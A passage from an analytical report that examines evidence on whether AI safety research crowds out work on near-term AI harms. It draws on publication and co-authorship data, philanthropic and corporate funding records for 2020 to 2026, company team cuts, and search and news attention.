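Silva and Oduro were more interested in whose harm counts as a safety problem than in the totals. They drew on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white, middle-class "Man", as if he represented all of humanity. In their view, AI safety does something similar when it classes some harms as catastrophes and others as bias, which it leaves to ethics. They expected that research on racial harm would stay out of the conferences where safety was growing, that safety papers would rely on evidence about models instead of people, and that papers would describe racial harm as bias and not as a safety problem. They also set out what results would contradict each expectation.

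They report that all three held. They found 254 papers focused on race, and 55% of these appeared at the three ethics conferences, which publish 2.5% of all the papers. The four machine learning conferences published 30 of them, under 1% of those conferences' safety and ethics papers. Only eight safety papers mentioned race, six of them only as an attribute in a dataset, and none named Black communities. Three of the 254 race-focused papers described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety.

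Silva and Oduro acknowledge that some of this follows from the sorting rules, which assign most research on bias in language models to ethics. They therefore also used measures that don't depend on the class, such as which words describe the harm in an abstract. None of the 91 safety papers that evaluate models for harm and trustworthiness made race a substantial subject, although biased outputs are part of that topic by definition. Several ethics papers found that filters for toxic language and even alignment training work badly for speakers of African American English. These are faults in safety tools, but the researchers published them as ethics research, so the people who build the tools may never see them.

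Silva and Oduro trace the pattern to the intellectual roots of AI safety, which they connect to eugenics. Paper counts can't test that explanation. Researchers may also send a study of dialect to an ethics conference because its reviewers know the subject. The finding that safety research rarely deals with racial harm seems solid whatever the cause.

The finding concerns exclusion, though, and provides little support for crowding out. Race-focused papers rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, and from 0.24% to 0.34% of all papers. They kept pace with the rest of ethics, making up 5–7% of ethics papers every year. The result is harder to reconcile with the claim that the two kinds of work help each other, because safety research grew enormously and there is no sign that research on race gained from it.

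### Turnover in shares and in papers

The same data suggest very high turnover when measured by each topic's share of safety papers, but not when measured by the number of papers. Between 2020 and 2025, agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers to 0.6%, and interpretability and related work on understanding models fell from 55.9% to 32.5%. The share of work on attacking, defending and constraining models more than tripled.

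| Group of topics | 2020 share | 2020 papers | 2025 share | 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% | 19 | 32.5% | about 417 |
| Agent foundations | 17.6% | 6 | 0.6% | about 8 |
| Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling | 18% | about 6 | 60% | about 770 |

Agent foundations went from six papers a year to about eight, although Silva and Oduro write that it "almost disappeared". They found 37 papers over the six years, so output hardly changed in between either. Interpretability's share of papers fell by 23 percentage points, while its number of papers grew to 22 times what it had been. Papers at these conferences give no sign that researchers dropped either direction, although agent foundations lost its main institution during the same years.

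Agent foundations accounted for one in every 1,160 papers at these conferences in 2020 and about one in every 2,500 in 2025, because its output held steady while the conferences grew. A student choosing a topic in 2025 would have found hundreds of potential colleagues in interpretability and perhaps a couple of dozen in agent foundations. But the complaint about turnover is that programmes end before they can produce results, and a small, steady output of papers doesn't show that. The 2020 percentages are also sensitive to small changes in the counts, since three more papers on agent foundations would have raised its share from 18% to 24%.

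These figures might not show two kinds of turnover. The groups are broad, so one interpretability method could replace another without changing the total. The counts also don't track individuals, so everyone who wrote the 19 papers from 2020 might have left interpretability by 2025, with newcomers writing the 417. That would be a serious loss of continuity in a research direction that looked healthy by paper count.

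### Who writes with whom

Author lists can show whether the same people work on both safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 safety and ethics papers by 20,690 authors from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers. They labeled papers "pure safety" if they matched only safety keywords, "pure ethics" if they matched only ethics keywords, and "mixed" if they matched both. They classified each author in the same way by adding up that author's papers, and studied collaborations among the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers.

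Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same camp. Given how many collaborations each camp has, the figure would be about 51% if people chose collaborators without regard to camp. They conclude that the divide is structural and not only rhetorical.

However, Roytburg and Miller also classed 51% of the same authors as mixed, which is hard to reconcile with two completely separate camps. They describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively on one side. But a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written a paper together, because the paper would have counted towards both their records and made at least one of them mixed. The cross-camp collaborations must therefore involve mixed authors, and the published percentages are consistent only if Roytburg and Miller assigned those authors to one camp or the other. If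 they did, half the people in the network may have a label that describes only part of their work.

Co-authors also tend to get the same label because the paper they share helps to classify both of them. Two people who wrote the same two papers and nothing else will always be in the same camp. Some separation between research fields is also normal. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, found that papers on computer vision cite one another about five times as often as chance would predict, and papers on language processing nearly as often, though the two fields are not generally thought to be in conflict. To show that safety and ethics are unusually separate, one would have to compare their co-authorships with those of such a pair.

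The 51% may also be too high. The safety keywords include "testing", "validation" and "honesty", so a fairness researcher could be counted as mixed just for describing an experiment. People with more papers also have more chances to match a keyword from the other list. But only 9.5% of papers are mixed, which suggests that many of these authors write some papers on safety and others on ethics. If so, the fields share many researchers, who have to decide how to divide their time. This overlap makes the divide look smaller, but it also makes crowding out more plausible, because completely separate fields would have few people to compete for.

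### The bridging authors

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the camps depends on very few people. They looked at the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers. The best-connected 1% of authors appeared on 58.0% of these chains, and the best-connected 5% appeared on 88.1%.

A few prolific people connect almost any research field, so Roytburg and Miller compared these figures with two kinds of random network. In one, they kept every collaboration but shuffled the safety and ethics labels. In the other, they rewired the collaborations at random but kept the number each author had.

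| Share of chains that pass through | Actual network | Shuffled labels | Rewired collaborations |
|---|---|---|---|
| the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| the top 5%, after removing 100 leading authors | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |

The actual figures are higher than the random ones, and the differences are statistically significant. But the top 1% of authors still carry 52.9% of the chains when the labels are shuffled, which removes the camps. Most of the dependence on a few authors therefore comes from how AI researchers collaborate in general rather than from anything specific to safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller say that removing leading authors makes connections collapse much faster in the actual network than in the random ones, but their figures for the top 5% show the opposite.

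They found that safety and ethics researchers are modestly less connected than they would be by chance. A chain of co-authors links 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs within five steps, against 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. But it links only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, compared with 23.6% within safety. An ethics researcher is thus slightly more likely to have a short chain to someone in safety than to another ethics researcher. Ethics seems to consist of many small groups, which would make it look distant from almost everything.

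Roytburg and Miller make three recommendations:

- Researchers should build shared benchmarks, for example one that requires a model to resist jailbreaks and treat demographic groups fairly at the same time.
- Conferences should run joint tracks, workshops and doctoral events that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both sides.
- Each field should borrow the other's methods. Interpretability could help with audits for bias, and participatory design, in which the people affected help to shape a system, could help decide which human values overseers should enforce.

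Judging by Silva and Oduro's data, the last of these has the most room to make a difference. Only 2.2% of ethics papers examine the inside of a model, compared with 37.6% of safety papers. Only 1.1% of safety papers use data from human participants, compared with 9.8% of ethics papers. Shared benchmarks would be easier to introduce, since 94% of safety papers and 69% of ethics papers already rely on automated metrics, but they would do little for people who study harm by interviewing those affected. None of the three would add money or researchers, so they would reduce competition between the fields only where one project could serve both.

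### How fast the rest of AI research changes

Whether turnover in AI safety is high depends on what it is compared with, and AI research in general moves in surges. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, studied 80,814 papers from five large conferences between 2017 and 2025. Major topics often stayed marginal for years and then spread across the conferences within one to three years. Fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword about language models until 2022, but 944 did in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Of 223 topics that already had at least ten papers in 2022, 30 at least tripled in one of the next three years.

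Safety research has followed this pattern. Silva and Oduro counted 160 safety papers in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025, an eightfold increase. Language-model papers roughly quadrupled over the same period. Interpretability was one of Khanbayov and Kurban's 30 fast-growing topics, and the number of papers on mechanistic interpretability rose from 13 in 2023 to 27 and then 100.

Topics that fall out of fashion may not shrink much. Neural machine translation was once a defining subject at the main language-processing conference. It peaked at 64 papers in 2019 and has been roughly flat since 2022, while the field grew rapidly. Agent foundations has followed a similar pattern on a much smaller scale, with six to eight papers a year.

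*Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimates much faster change. It analysed 13,388 papers that users of the AI platform Hugging Face had picked out as notable, and found that the typical topic took eight months to reach its largest share of papers and one month to lose half of that share. If safety research changed this quickly, programmes would struggle to hire anyone before their topics faded. But these are trending papers, only 2–3% of those posted to the main preprint server, and many of the topics are tiny. For example, a topic with 16 papers spread over eight months averages two a month, but if five happen to appear in March and two in April, it seems to have lost more than half its prominence. The estimate describes what people were excited about in a given month, and is weak evidence of what researchers were working on.

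Du and colleagues also found that mentions of RLHF fell quickly among trending papers on reinforcement learning. About a quarter of these papers mentioned RLHF in mid-2024, and by early 2025 about 65% mentioned GRPO, a newer method that became popular for training models to reason. Researchers may still have been using RLHF but mentioning it less because it had become routine. The same study found that mechanistic interpretability held a stable share of trending papers, while Khanbayov and Kurban found that the number of accepted conference papers on it nearly quadrupled in a year.

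Studies that follow individual researchers show less change. Li and colleagues took the 3,000 most prolific authors in each of five AI subfields and compared the mix of topics in their papers from one five-year period to the next. Because the typical change was small, they described authors' interests as generally stable. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) recorded 918,862 changes of main subfield among 3.7 million computer scientists, about one for every four people. About 54% of those changes were moves into AI, most often by mid-career researchers who were already moderately well established.

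Lu and colleagues consider this concentration harmful. They argue that a field that converges on its winning approach loses the variety of ideas from which the next breakthrough would come, and computer scientists' attention has narrowed to fewer ideas since 2017. Narrowing is different from high turnover, though both can happen at once if everyone leaves the old topics for the same new one. Du and colleagues found that the variety of topics among trending AI papers stayed about the same for three years, so the evidence of narrowing is mixed even for AI as a whole.

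Neither study of individual researchers would detect the kind of turnover that worries people in AI safety. Lu and colleagues divided computer science into only three subfields: AI, systems and theory. Li and colleagues used finer categories, but someone who moved from agent foundations to interpretability and then to evaluations could have been counted under artificial intelligence throughout. The choice of categories changed the result in *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026), which compares language-processing researchers who moved to other conferences with those who stayed. In broad categories, where about 74% of papers fall under "Artificial Intelligence", both groups seemed to have barely changed their topics. Finer categories showed that the researchers who moved had drifted considerably further than those who stayed.

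No study seems to follow AI safety researchers from one direction to another in this way, though most of the data needed for one exists. Silva and Oduro labelled every safety paper by topic but didn't track the authors, while Roytburg and Miller tracked authors but didn't divide safety into directions. Combining the two would show how many people who published on interpretability in 2021 were still doing so in 2025.

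The answer would rest on a small group, however, because about 78% of authors in Roytburg and Miller's data had only one paper and so can't show a change of direction. Silva and Oduro found only 160 safety papers from 2020 to 2022. Of all the safety papers they found, 85% appeared in 2024 and 2025, so most of what these conferences have published on AI safety is too recent for anyone to have abandoned it.

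## Grants and other funding records

Foundations are giving AI safety several times as much money as they did two years ago. No foundation is clearly known to have cut its grants for work on near-term harms to pay for this. It is harder to say whether near-term work would otherwise have received more, because nobody seems to add up its funding.

### What the genealogy's figures cover

*A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field posted on the forum LessWrong in July 2026, includes a dataset of 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, involving 129 actors and 18 research directions. Each row records one event, such as a founding, a paper or a grant, with its date, its source, any sum of money and the author's confidence in it. The author warns that the number of events in a year depends partly on how thoroughly one searches for events from that year, and that recent years got the most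 thorough search. The author also says that the dataset can't establish why a direction rose or fell.

The dataset includes 79 itemised grants worth $763.6 million. Philanthropists gave about $415 million of this, governments $339 million and companies $9 million. Philanthropists were almost the only funders until about 2023, when several governments began to fund safety institutes and research programmes. The author concludes that government funding then overtook philanthropic funding.

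Later figures contradict that conclusion. Coefficient Giving, the foundation known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025. That is more than all the government money in the dataset, for all countries and years combined. The dataset has only $177 million in itemised grants from the foundation since it began.

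Some of the government figures are also too high for a comparison of annual spending. The author counted Canada's five-year budget and Australia's four-year budget in full. At the author's exchange rate, the $159 million for the UK's AI Security Institute matches £100 million plus all £27 million of its Alignment Project. But the institute names Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences among the project's backers, so some of that money isn't the government's.

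The author keeps four kinds of money apart:

- itemised grants, worth $763.6 million;
- donors' own annual totals, which come to about $304.5 million for Open Philanthropy;
- venture investment in safety start-ups, worth $268.5 million;
- pledges, organisations' budgets and estimates for the whole field.

Adding these figures together would count many dollars twice. Open Philanthropy's $177 million in itemised grants and its $304.5 million in annual totals are two partial records of the same giving. An estimate of the whole field's spending in 2019 already includes each organisation's budget. The figures also cover different kinds of money, since a pledge may never be paid, and venture investors, unlike donors, expect a profit.

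Trends within one type of funding can also be misleading. Open Philanthropy's technical safety funding rose from $6.6 million in 2016 to $43.2 million in 2017, but $30 million of that was a single grant to OpenAI. The author also reports that funding for governance grew 46-fold, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. That series apparently leaves out the $55 million Open Philanthropy committed in 2019 to found a policy centre at Georgetown University, and including it would make 2019 the peak.

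The author counted $1.04 million in grants for interpretability and about 1,220 preprints on it from 2020 to 2025. That is roughly $850 a paper, less than a month's pay for a researcher. The author takes this as a sign that attention has grown faster than funding. A better explanation is that most of the money isn't recorded as interpretability grants. Anthropic and Google DeepMind pay their own interpretability researchers, universities pay professors, and general fellowships support many students. The interpretability start-up Goodfire also raised $50 million from investors, which the author rightly leaves out of the grant total. We therefore can't tell from that total whether interpretability is short of money.

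A larger database shows how much the 79 grants leave out. Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, launched Trace in August 2026 with records of $2.8 billion in AI safety funding across 4,500 grants, according to *Announcing Trace*. By November it covered $3.5 billion and more than 4,900 grants. However, AI assigns most of the cause-area labels, and Manifund enters its best guesses for funders that don't report their donations.

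### Totals for 2025 and 2026

The most useful annual figures come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which lists 13 funders. The table gives its figures as of 1 November, in millions of dollars.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
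| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| Sum | 566 | 1,852 |

Funding appears to have more than tripled in a year, but the sums are rough. Some money is counted twice, for example when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes its own grants. Longview's $200 million is a target from a hiring page it has since taken down. The totals also leave out government institutes and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams.

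Coefficient Giving's own figures support the trend. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Most of this growth does not come from people recently persuaded to give by alarm about AI. An earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* observed that AI's rising prominence had not yet brought in much money from new converts. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, the investor Jaan Tallinn, long its main donor, is providing $34.1 million of the main 2026 round, about what the fund recommended in all of 2025. The increase comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who is providing $29 million. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are also Coefficient Giving's main donors.

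The budget for AI safety has grown largely because the same few donors decided to spend more. This spending crowds out near-term AI work only if the money would otherwise have gone there, but Moskovitz and Tuna's other large causes are global health and animal welfare. Coefficient Giving says it is increasing its giving to both of those too.

### Money for near-term harms

The best-documented commitment to near-term work comes from Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that launched in October 2025. Its members promise $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. They are the Doris Duke, Ford, Lumina, Kapor, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations, the Omidyar Network and the Siegel Family Endowment. They plan to fund projects on democracy, education, culture, work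 and security, and they count automated credit decisions under security. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) describes their aim as reducing wealthy developers' control over the technology.

The pledge averages $100 million a year, a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. The grants made public so far total much less. According to Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, the coalition's shared fund awarded $8 million in its first round in May 2026. Ten organisations got $500,000 each, including DAIR, whose founder Timnit Gebru helped write the 2023 reply to the pause letter. The other $3 million went to a project on how communities can influence AI. A further $10 million was for an open call, which Humanity AI (2026) launched in September for projects led by workers,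 students, artists and other communities.

Members will also make their own grants that count towards the $500 million. Unless they publish a list, outsiders can't tell how much of the total is new. A foundation that already funded research on AI and work might renew an old grant and count it towards the pledge.

Other commitments are large but harder to classify.

| Commitment | Amount | What it pays for |
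|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Economic Futures Research Fund | $200 million | Outside research on preparing society for AI's economic effects |
| Anthropic's national fellowship programme | $150 million | Early-career professionals who help communities benefit from AI |
| OpenAI Foundation's People-First AI Fund | $50 million in 2025 and again in 2026 | Community non-profits, including arts groups and local news |
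| Coefficient Giving's call on health and wellbeing | $10–30 million | Managing AI's effects, especially in poorer countries |

The first of these fits the definition of near-term work fairly well. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) includes retraining, income support for people who lose their jobs to AI, and ways to give workers a stake in the growth it brings. The fellowships, which Fortune (2026) reported in June, are closer to promoting AI's benefits. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes unrestricted grants to 163 organisations that want to explore how AI could strengthen their work. A theatre that uses its grant to try out AI tools is not reducing any harm, so it would be a mistake to compare the whole $100 million with spending on extinction risk.

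No funder-by-funder list like Manifund's seems to exist for work on near-term harms, and there is no reliable funding total for 2025 or 2026. Public research money makes a total especially hard to compile. For example, AI Forge, run jointly by the US research agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for work on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance. A robustness grant might improve a hospital's diagnostic software or help contain a superintelligence, and it would look the same in the budget either way. Ordinary university salaries and science grants also pay for much of the research on fairness and privacy, but they aren't recorded as AI ethics funding.

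This probably explains why the gap in philanthropy looks so much wider than the gap in publications. In 2025, the 13 funders on Manifund's list gave more than five times Humanity AI's annual average, yet the leading conferences accepted almost as many ethics papers as safety papers. Philanthropic records therefore exaggerate how short of money near-term research is, although they may be accurate for advocacy groups, because few of those can rely on university salaries.

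### Do the same donors pay for both?

Some donors fund both kinds of work. The Packard Foundation belongs to Humanity AI, a coalition focused on near-term harms, and has also funded the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where leading scientists discuss how to reduce AI's risks. Packard's grant record, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, lists $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. The funding halved after Packard joined the coalition, as we would expect if near-term work were crowding out existential-risk work. But this is one small grant, and the first payment came from a budget for special initiatives while the second came from Packard's regular programme on democracy and rights. The foundation may simply have moved from a one-off gift to continuing support.

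Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of work on AI catastrophe, however, added a programme on nearer effects in the same year that it tripled its safety budget. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes the new programme's call for projects on AI's risks and benefits for people in low- and middle-income countries. The new programme is at most about 3% of the size of the safety programme, so the two may be complements, but only weakly.

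The OpenAI Foundation has put existential-risk and near-term work in the same team. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that its "AI resilience" programme covers model safety, the safety of young users and preparation for biological threats. The foundation's total budget is growing very fast, but the fixed-budget model could still describe how a programme officer divides one year's allocation.

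Existing records make displacement hard to find even if it happens. If a foundation declined an application about biased lending because it preferred one about human extinction, the applicant would know only that it got no money. To detect such cases, a researcher would need the foundation's list of rejected applications and the reasons for each, which funders almost never publish. The lack of a documented case is therefore weak evidence against displacement, although a large switch by a well-known foundation would probably have attracted attention.

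### Competition for people

The two kinds of work may compete more for people than for money. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its growth, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It encourages grantees to ask for bigger budgets partly so that they can pay higher salaries and compete for talent. A university ethics group could keep its grant but still lose its best engineer to a safety organisation.

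By November 2026, BlueDot Impact had awarded 95 career transition grants, worth $5.65 million in total and about $59,000 on average, to people switching to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. If many recipients left research on privacy or discrimination, the grants crowded out near-term work even though no money moved between budgets. Near-term work lost nothing if most came from fields such as advertising or finance. BlueDot presumably knows what its grantees did before, so this version of the distraction argument would be easy to test.

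Grantmakers are scarce too, and a new donor can add $1 billion to the field much faster than it can add people who know how to spend it. Jacob Trefethen left his job as a managing director at Coefficient Giving to run the OpenAI Foundation's work on diseases. Michael Belinsky, who led AI safety funding at Schmidt Sciences, joined the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026, and by November Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor.

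### Cuts to company teams

Companies have cut both ethics teams and safety teams. Twitter laid off most of its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in early 2023, while hurrying to put OpenAI's models into its products, but kept a separate office for responsible AI. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team after ten months. The team worked on controlling AI more capable than people, and OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the company's computing power over four years.

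If extinction research had displaced ethics work, we would expect companies that closed ethics teams to give those teams' posts or budgets to extinction researchers. Neither Twitter nor Microsoft is known to have done this. Twitter was cutting costs across the company, and Microsoft was racing to release products. When Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, left OpenAI, he said that safety there had also taken second place to products.

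The cuts are thus better evidence that both kinds of team compete with a company's commercial priorities. The teams could still compete with each other. An executive who agrees to pay for 20 researchers on "responsible AI" has to decide what they will study, and may prefer subjects that don't delay the next release. But companies seldom publish such budgets, and it is hard to tell from job titles what people work on.

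### The FTX collapse

The FTX Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried financed from his cryptocurrency business, was briefly one of the largest donors to AI safety. The genealogy reports $18.7 million in grants to named AI safety recipients between February and August 2022, and estimates the total at about $32 million. FTX went bankrupt that November, the fund stopped paying, and some recipients had to return what they had received.

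The author contrasts the $18.7 million with the roughly $160 million that the Future Fund reportedly pledged at launch. This comparison overstates the shortfall in AI safety funding, because the fund also supported other causes, such as preventing pandemics, and the $18.7 million leaves out AI safety grants whose recipients the author couldn't name.

Other donors made up much of the loss. By the author's count, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants rose from $18.1 million in 2022 to $42.3 million in 2023. The fund's own chart now shows $33 million for 2023, but even that smaller increase would cover about 80% of the $18.7 million loss. Some organisations still received much less. Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, received $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy and $6.6 million from FTX in 2022. In 2023 it received $5.3 million from Open Philanthropy and nothing from FTX,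 so recorded support from the two fell by 69%. Some of the 2022 money may have been for later years, in which case the amount Redwood could spend fell by less.

Redwood survived, and Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million for it over two years. An organisation with smaller reserves, or a researcher who had left a job because of an FTX grant, might have run out of money before finding another donor. We can learn little about such cases from the field's total funding.

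The collapse is also a poor test of whether near-term work gains when existential-risk funding falls. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, which changed how much donors cared about AI. There is also no annual total for near-term funding before or after, so even a large effect would go undetected.

### Continuity while funding grows

Even as AI safety funding grew, several funders closed or paused programmes in 2025 and 2026, which can disrupt researchers' work. The Long-Term Future Fund had made 100 to 200 grants a year, many to individuals, but made only 20 in 2025 and closed in August 2026. The Future of Life Institute paused its doctoral fellowship while reassessing it. Schmidt Sciences had promised decisions on two of three AI safety competitions by the summer, but by November it had not announced winners for any of the three. The Navigation Fund announced $20 million a year for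 AI safety, but that money never seems to have arrived.

Other funders replaced much of this money. BlueDot made more than 1,200 small grants in 2026, and the Long-Term Future Fund passed its pending applications to a new grant round elsewhere. This keeps the field's total funding up, but a researcher with a half-finished project has to persuade a new funder with different preferences. Donors' preferences are also hard to predict. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected "Freedom", one of three tracks in its 2026 round, to distribute $2–4 million, but it distributed $31 million, more than either of the other tracks.

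Coefficient Giving has changed its methods in ways that both help and hurt continuity. It now makes longer and larger grants to organisations it trusts, including $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. But even a three-year grant covers only half of a six-year programme. In 2025 it also set up a team to plan for transformative AI arriving within a few years, while its other AI teams hedge across different timelines. It has also shortened its grant investigations, and approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. Fast approval greatly helps a project that is about to run out of money, but it gives the funder less time to distinguish new evidence from fashion.

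Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* gives an example of early funding with lasting results. Four people who make grants through Manifund gave $143,000 to start a research group called Timaeus in August 2023, which later merged into Resolution. Manifund chose this example while raising money for the same programme, so it is evidence that early grants can have lasting results, but not of how often they do.

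The larger danger to continuity is dependence on one donor. Coefficient Giving provided 72% of the 2025 money in Manifund's table. If it had withdrawn that year as suddenly as FTX collapsed, no other donor could have replaced it. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, the foundation has acknowledged how much of the funding it provides and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Transformer gets most of its own money from Coefficient Giving. Manifund estimates that the foundation's share will fall to 54% in 2026, but that figure understates the dependence, because Moskovitz, who funds Coefficient Giving, also provides some of the money that other funders on the list give away.

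### New money from AI companies

Far more money may be coming. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic's share sale in late 2026 valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the sale price, and the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Many of its 5,300 employees are also newly rich, and the company matches their gifts of shares. One estimate is that American AI companies' valuations could add $37 billion or more a year to charitable giving.

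These sums are still mostly on paper. The same pledge would have been worth about $21 billion based on the founders' estimated wealth in January, and its value could fall as fast as it rose. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Much of the money will go to other causes, such as malaria and animal welfare.

The OpenAI Foundation gave away only $7.6 million in 2024, but its stake in OpenAI is worth around $130 billion. In March 2026 OpenAI said that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in disease research, jobs, community programmes and AI resilience. A larger promise of $25 billion has no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). By late September the foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million. In June it was preparing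 more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, but by November it had not published a list of them.

With money on this scale, a fixed budget is a poor model of philanthropy for AI. If Anthropic's founders gave away their $112 billion evenly over 20 years, they would give $5.6 billion a year. A tenth of that would add $560 million a year for AI safety, and a fiftieth would add $112 million for work on near-term harms. The near-term money alone would exceed Humanity AI's annual average. Neither gain would take anything from existing grants, though near-term work might still end up with a smaller share of the total, and the two fields would compete harder for people able to use the money.

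The new donors may also change which near-term harms get attention. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has linked the founders' pledge to his fear of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" (Fortune, January 2026). The company's research fund also focuses on jobs and income. Donors who made their money from AI may be less eager to fund lawsuits over training data or campaigns against their own products. Critics worry that these donors may also be less eager to fund safety groups that want to halt AI development.

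Some organisations will refuse the money anyway. METR doesn't accept donations from AI companies or their executives, and the Astralis Foundation won't take money from the major companies or their employees. Groups that hold AI companies to account have good reason to do the same, but they will then depend on donors such as the Humanity AI foundations, whose budgets may not grow with Anthropic's share price. Funding for the industry's harshest critics could therefore stay nearly fixed while funding for almost everyone else grows rapidly.

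## News coverage and public attention

In the Zurich experiments, everyone in a group read the same few headlines. Outside an experiment, editors decide which stories people see. Stories about extinction could therefore displace stories about present harms such as biased software, so that fewer people hear about those harms, even if reading about extinction leaves people just as worried about bias. Coverage of extinction risk has surged twice, in the spring of 2023 and in September 2026.

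### Grunewald's study of 2023

Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, made the first systematic check of the distraction argument in December 2023, after noticing that people on both sides asserted their views without looking at data. Grunewald disclosed being closer to the existential-risk camp. The check covered five kinds of evidence: Google searches, the Twitter followings of AI ethics advocates, grants to ethics organisations, new policy, and the history of environmentalism.

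The search data covered 14 topics, including particular harms, advocates such as Joy Buolamwini, and organisations such as the AI Now Institute. Interest in 11 of the 14 was higher after the alarm of spring 2023 than between ChatGPT's release and the alarm. Grunewald then tried to estimate how much of the change was due to interest in existential risk, using a model in which general interest in AI also affects every topic. The table shows the four topics with a statistically distinguishable effect, along with algorithmic bias. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how much searches for a topic usually vary.

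| Search topic | Estimated effect of one extra unit of interest in existential risk | 95% interval | Actual change after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 | +0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 | −0.1 |

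Searches for "AI ethics" rose by one standard deviation, but the model implies that they would have risen slightly more without the interest in extinction. Searches for Bender fell, and the model implies that they would have fallen further without that interest. If the model is right, a reader who looked only at the last column would misjudge the effect of interest in extinction in both cases.

Grunewald names copyright as the one possible exception to the finding that attention to existential risk did not reduce interest in current harms. But the interval for "AI ethics" is also entirely below zero, and that search is more relevant because people look up copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. The effect for "AI ethics" is small, however, and searches for algorithmic bias, which is even closer to critics' concerns, show no sign of a decrease.

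Grunewald admits that the model is inaccurate, because it assumes that no hidden cause affects both existential risk and the other topics. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter, to which Bender and her co-authors publicly objected, is an obvious example, since it could have led people to search for both extinction and Bender. Some of them were presumably more interested in the quarrel than in worker exploitation or data theft, so searches for an advocate are a poor measure of attention to the harms she studies.

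The same problem affects the Twitter data. Ethics advocates gained followers faster during and after the alarm than before it. Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, each had a sudden jump in followers. Whittaker was then calling existential risk a "ghost story" that hijacked attention, so people may have followed her for her views on extinction.

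In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years. That is about $443,000 a year, compared with about $114,000 a year under a 2021 grant. Ford's annual support for DAIR rose from about $333,000 to $550,000. However, Grunewald lists no successor to a $1 million grant that DAIR received from the MacArthur Foundation in 2021. Foundations can also take months to respond to a change in public mood. These grants rule out an immediate collapse in funding for two well-known organisations, but not for smaller ones.

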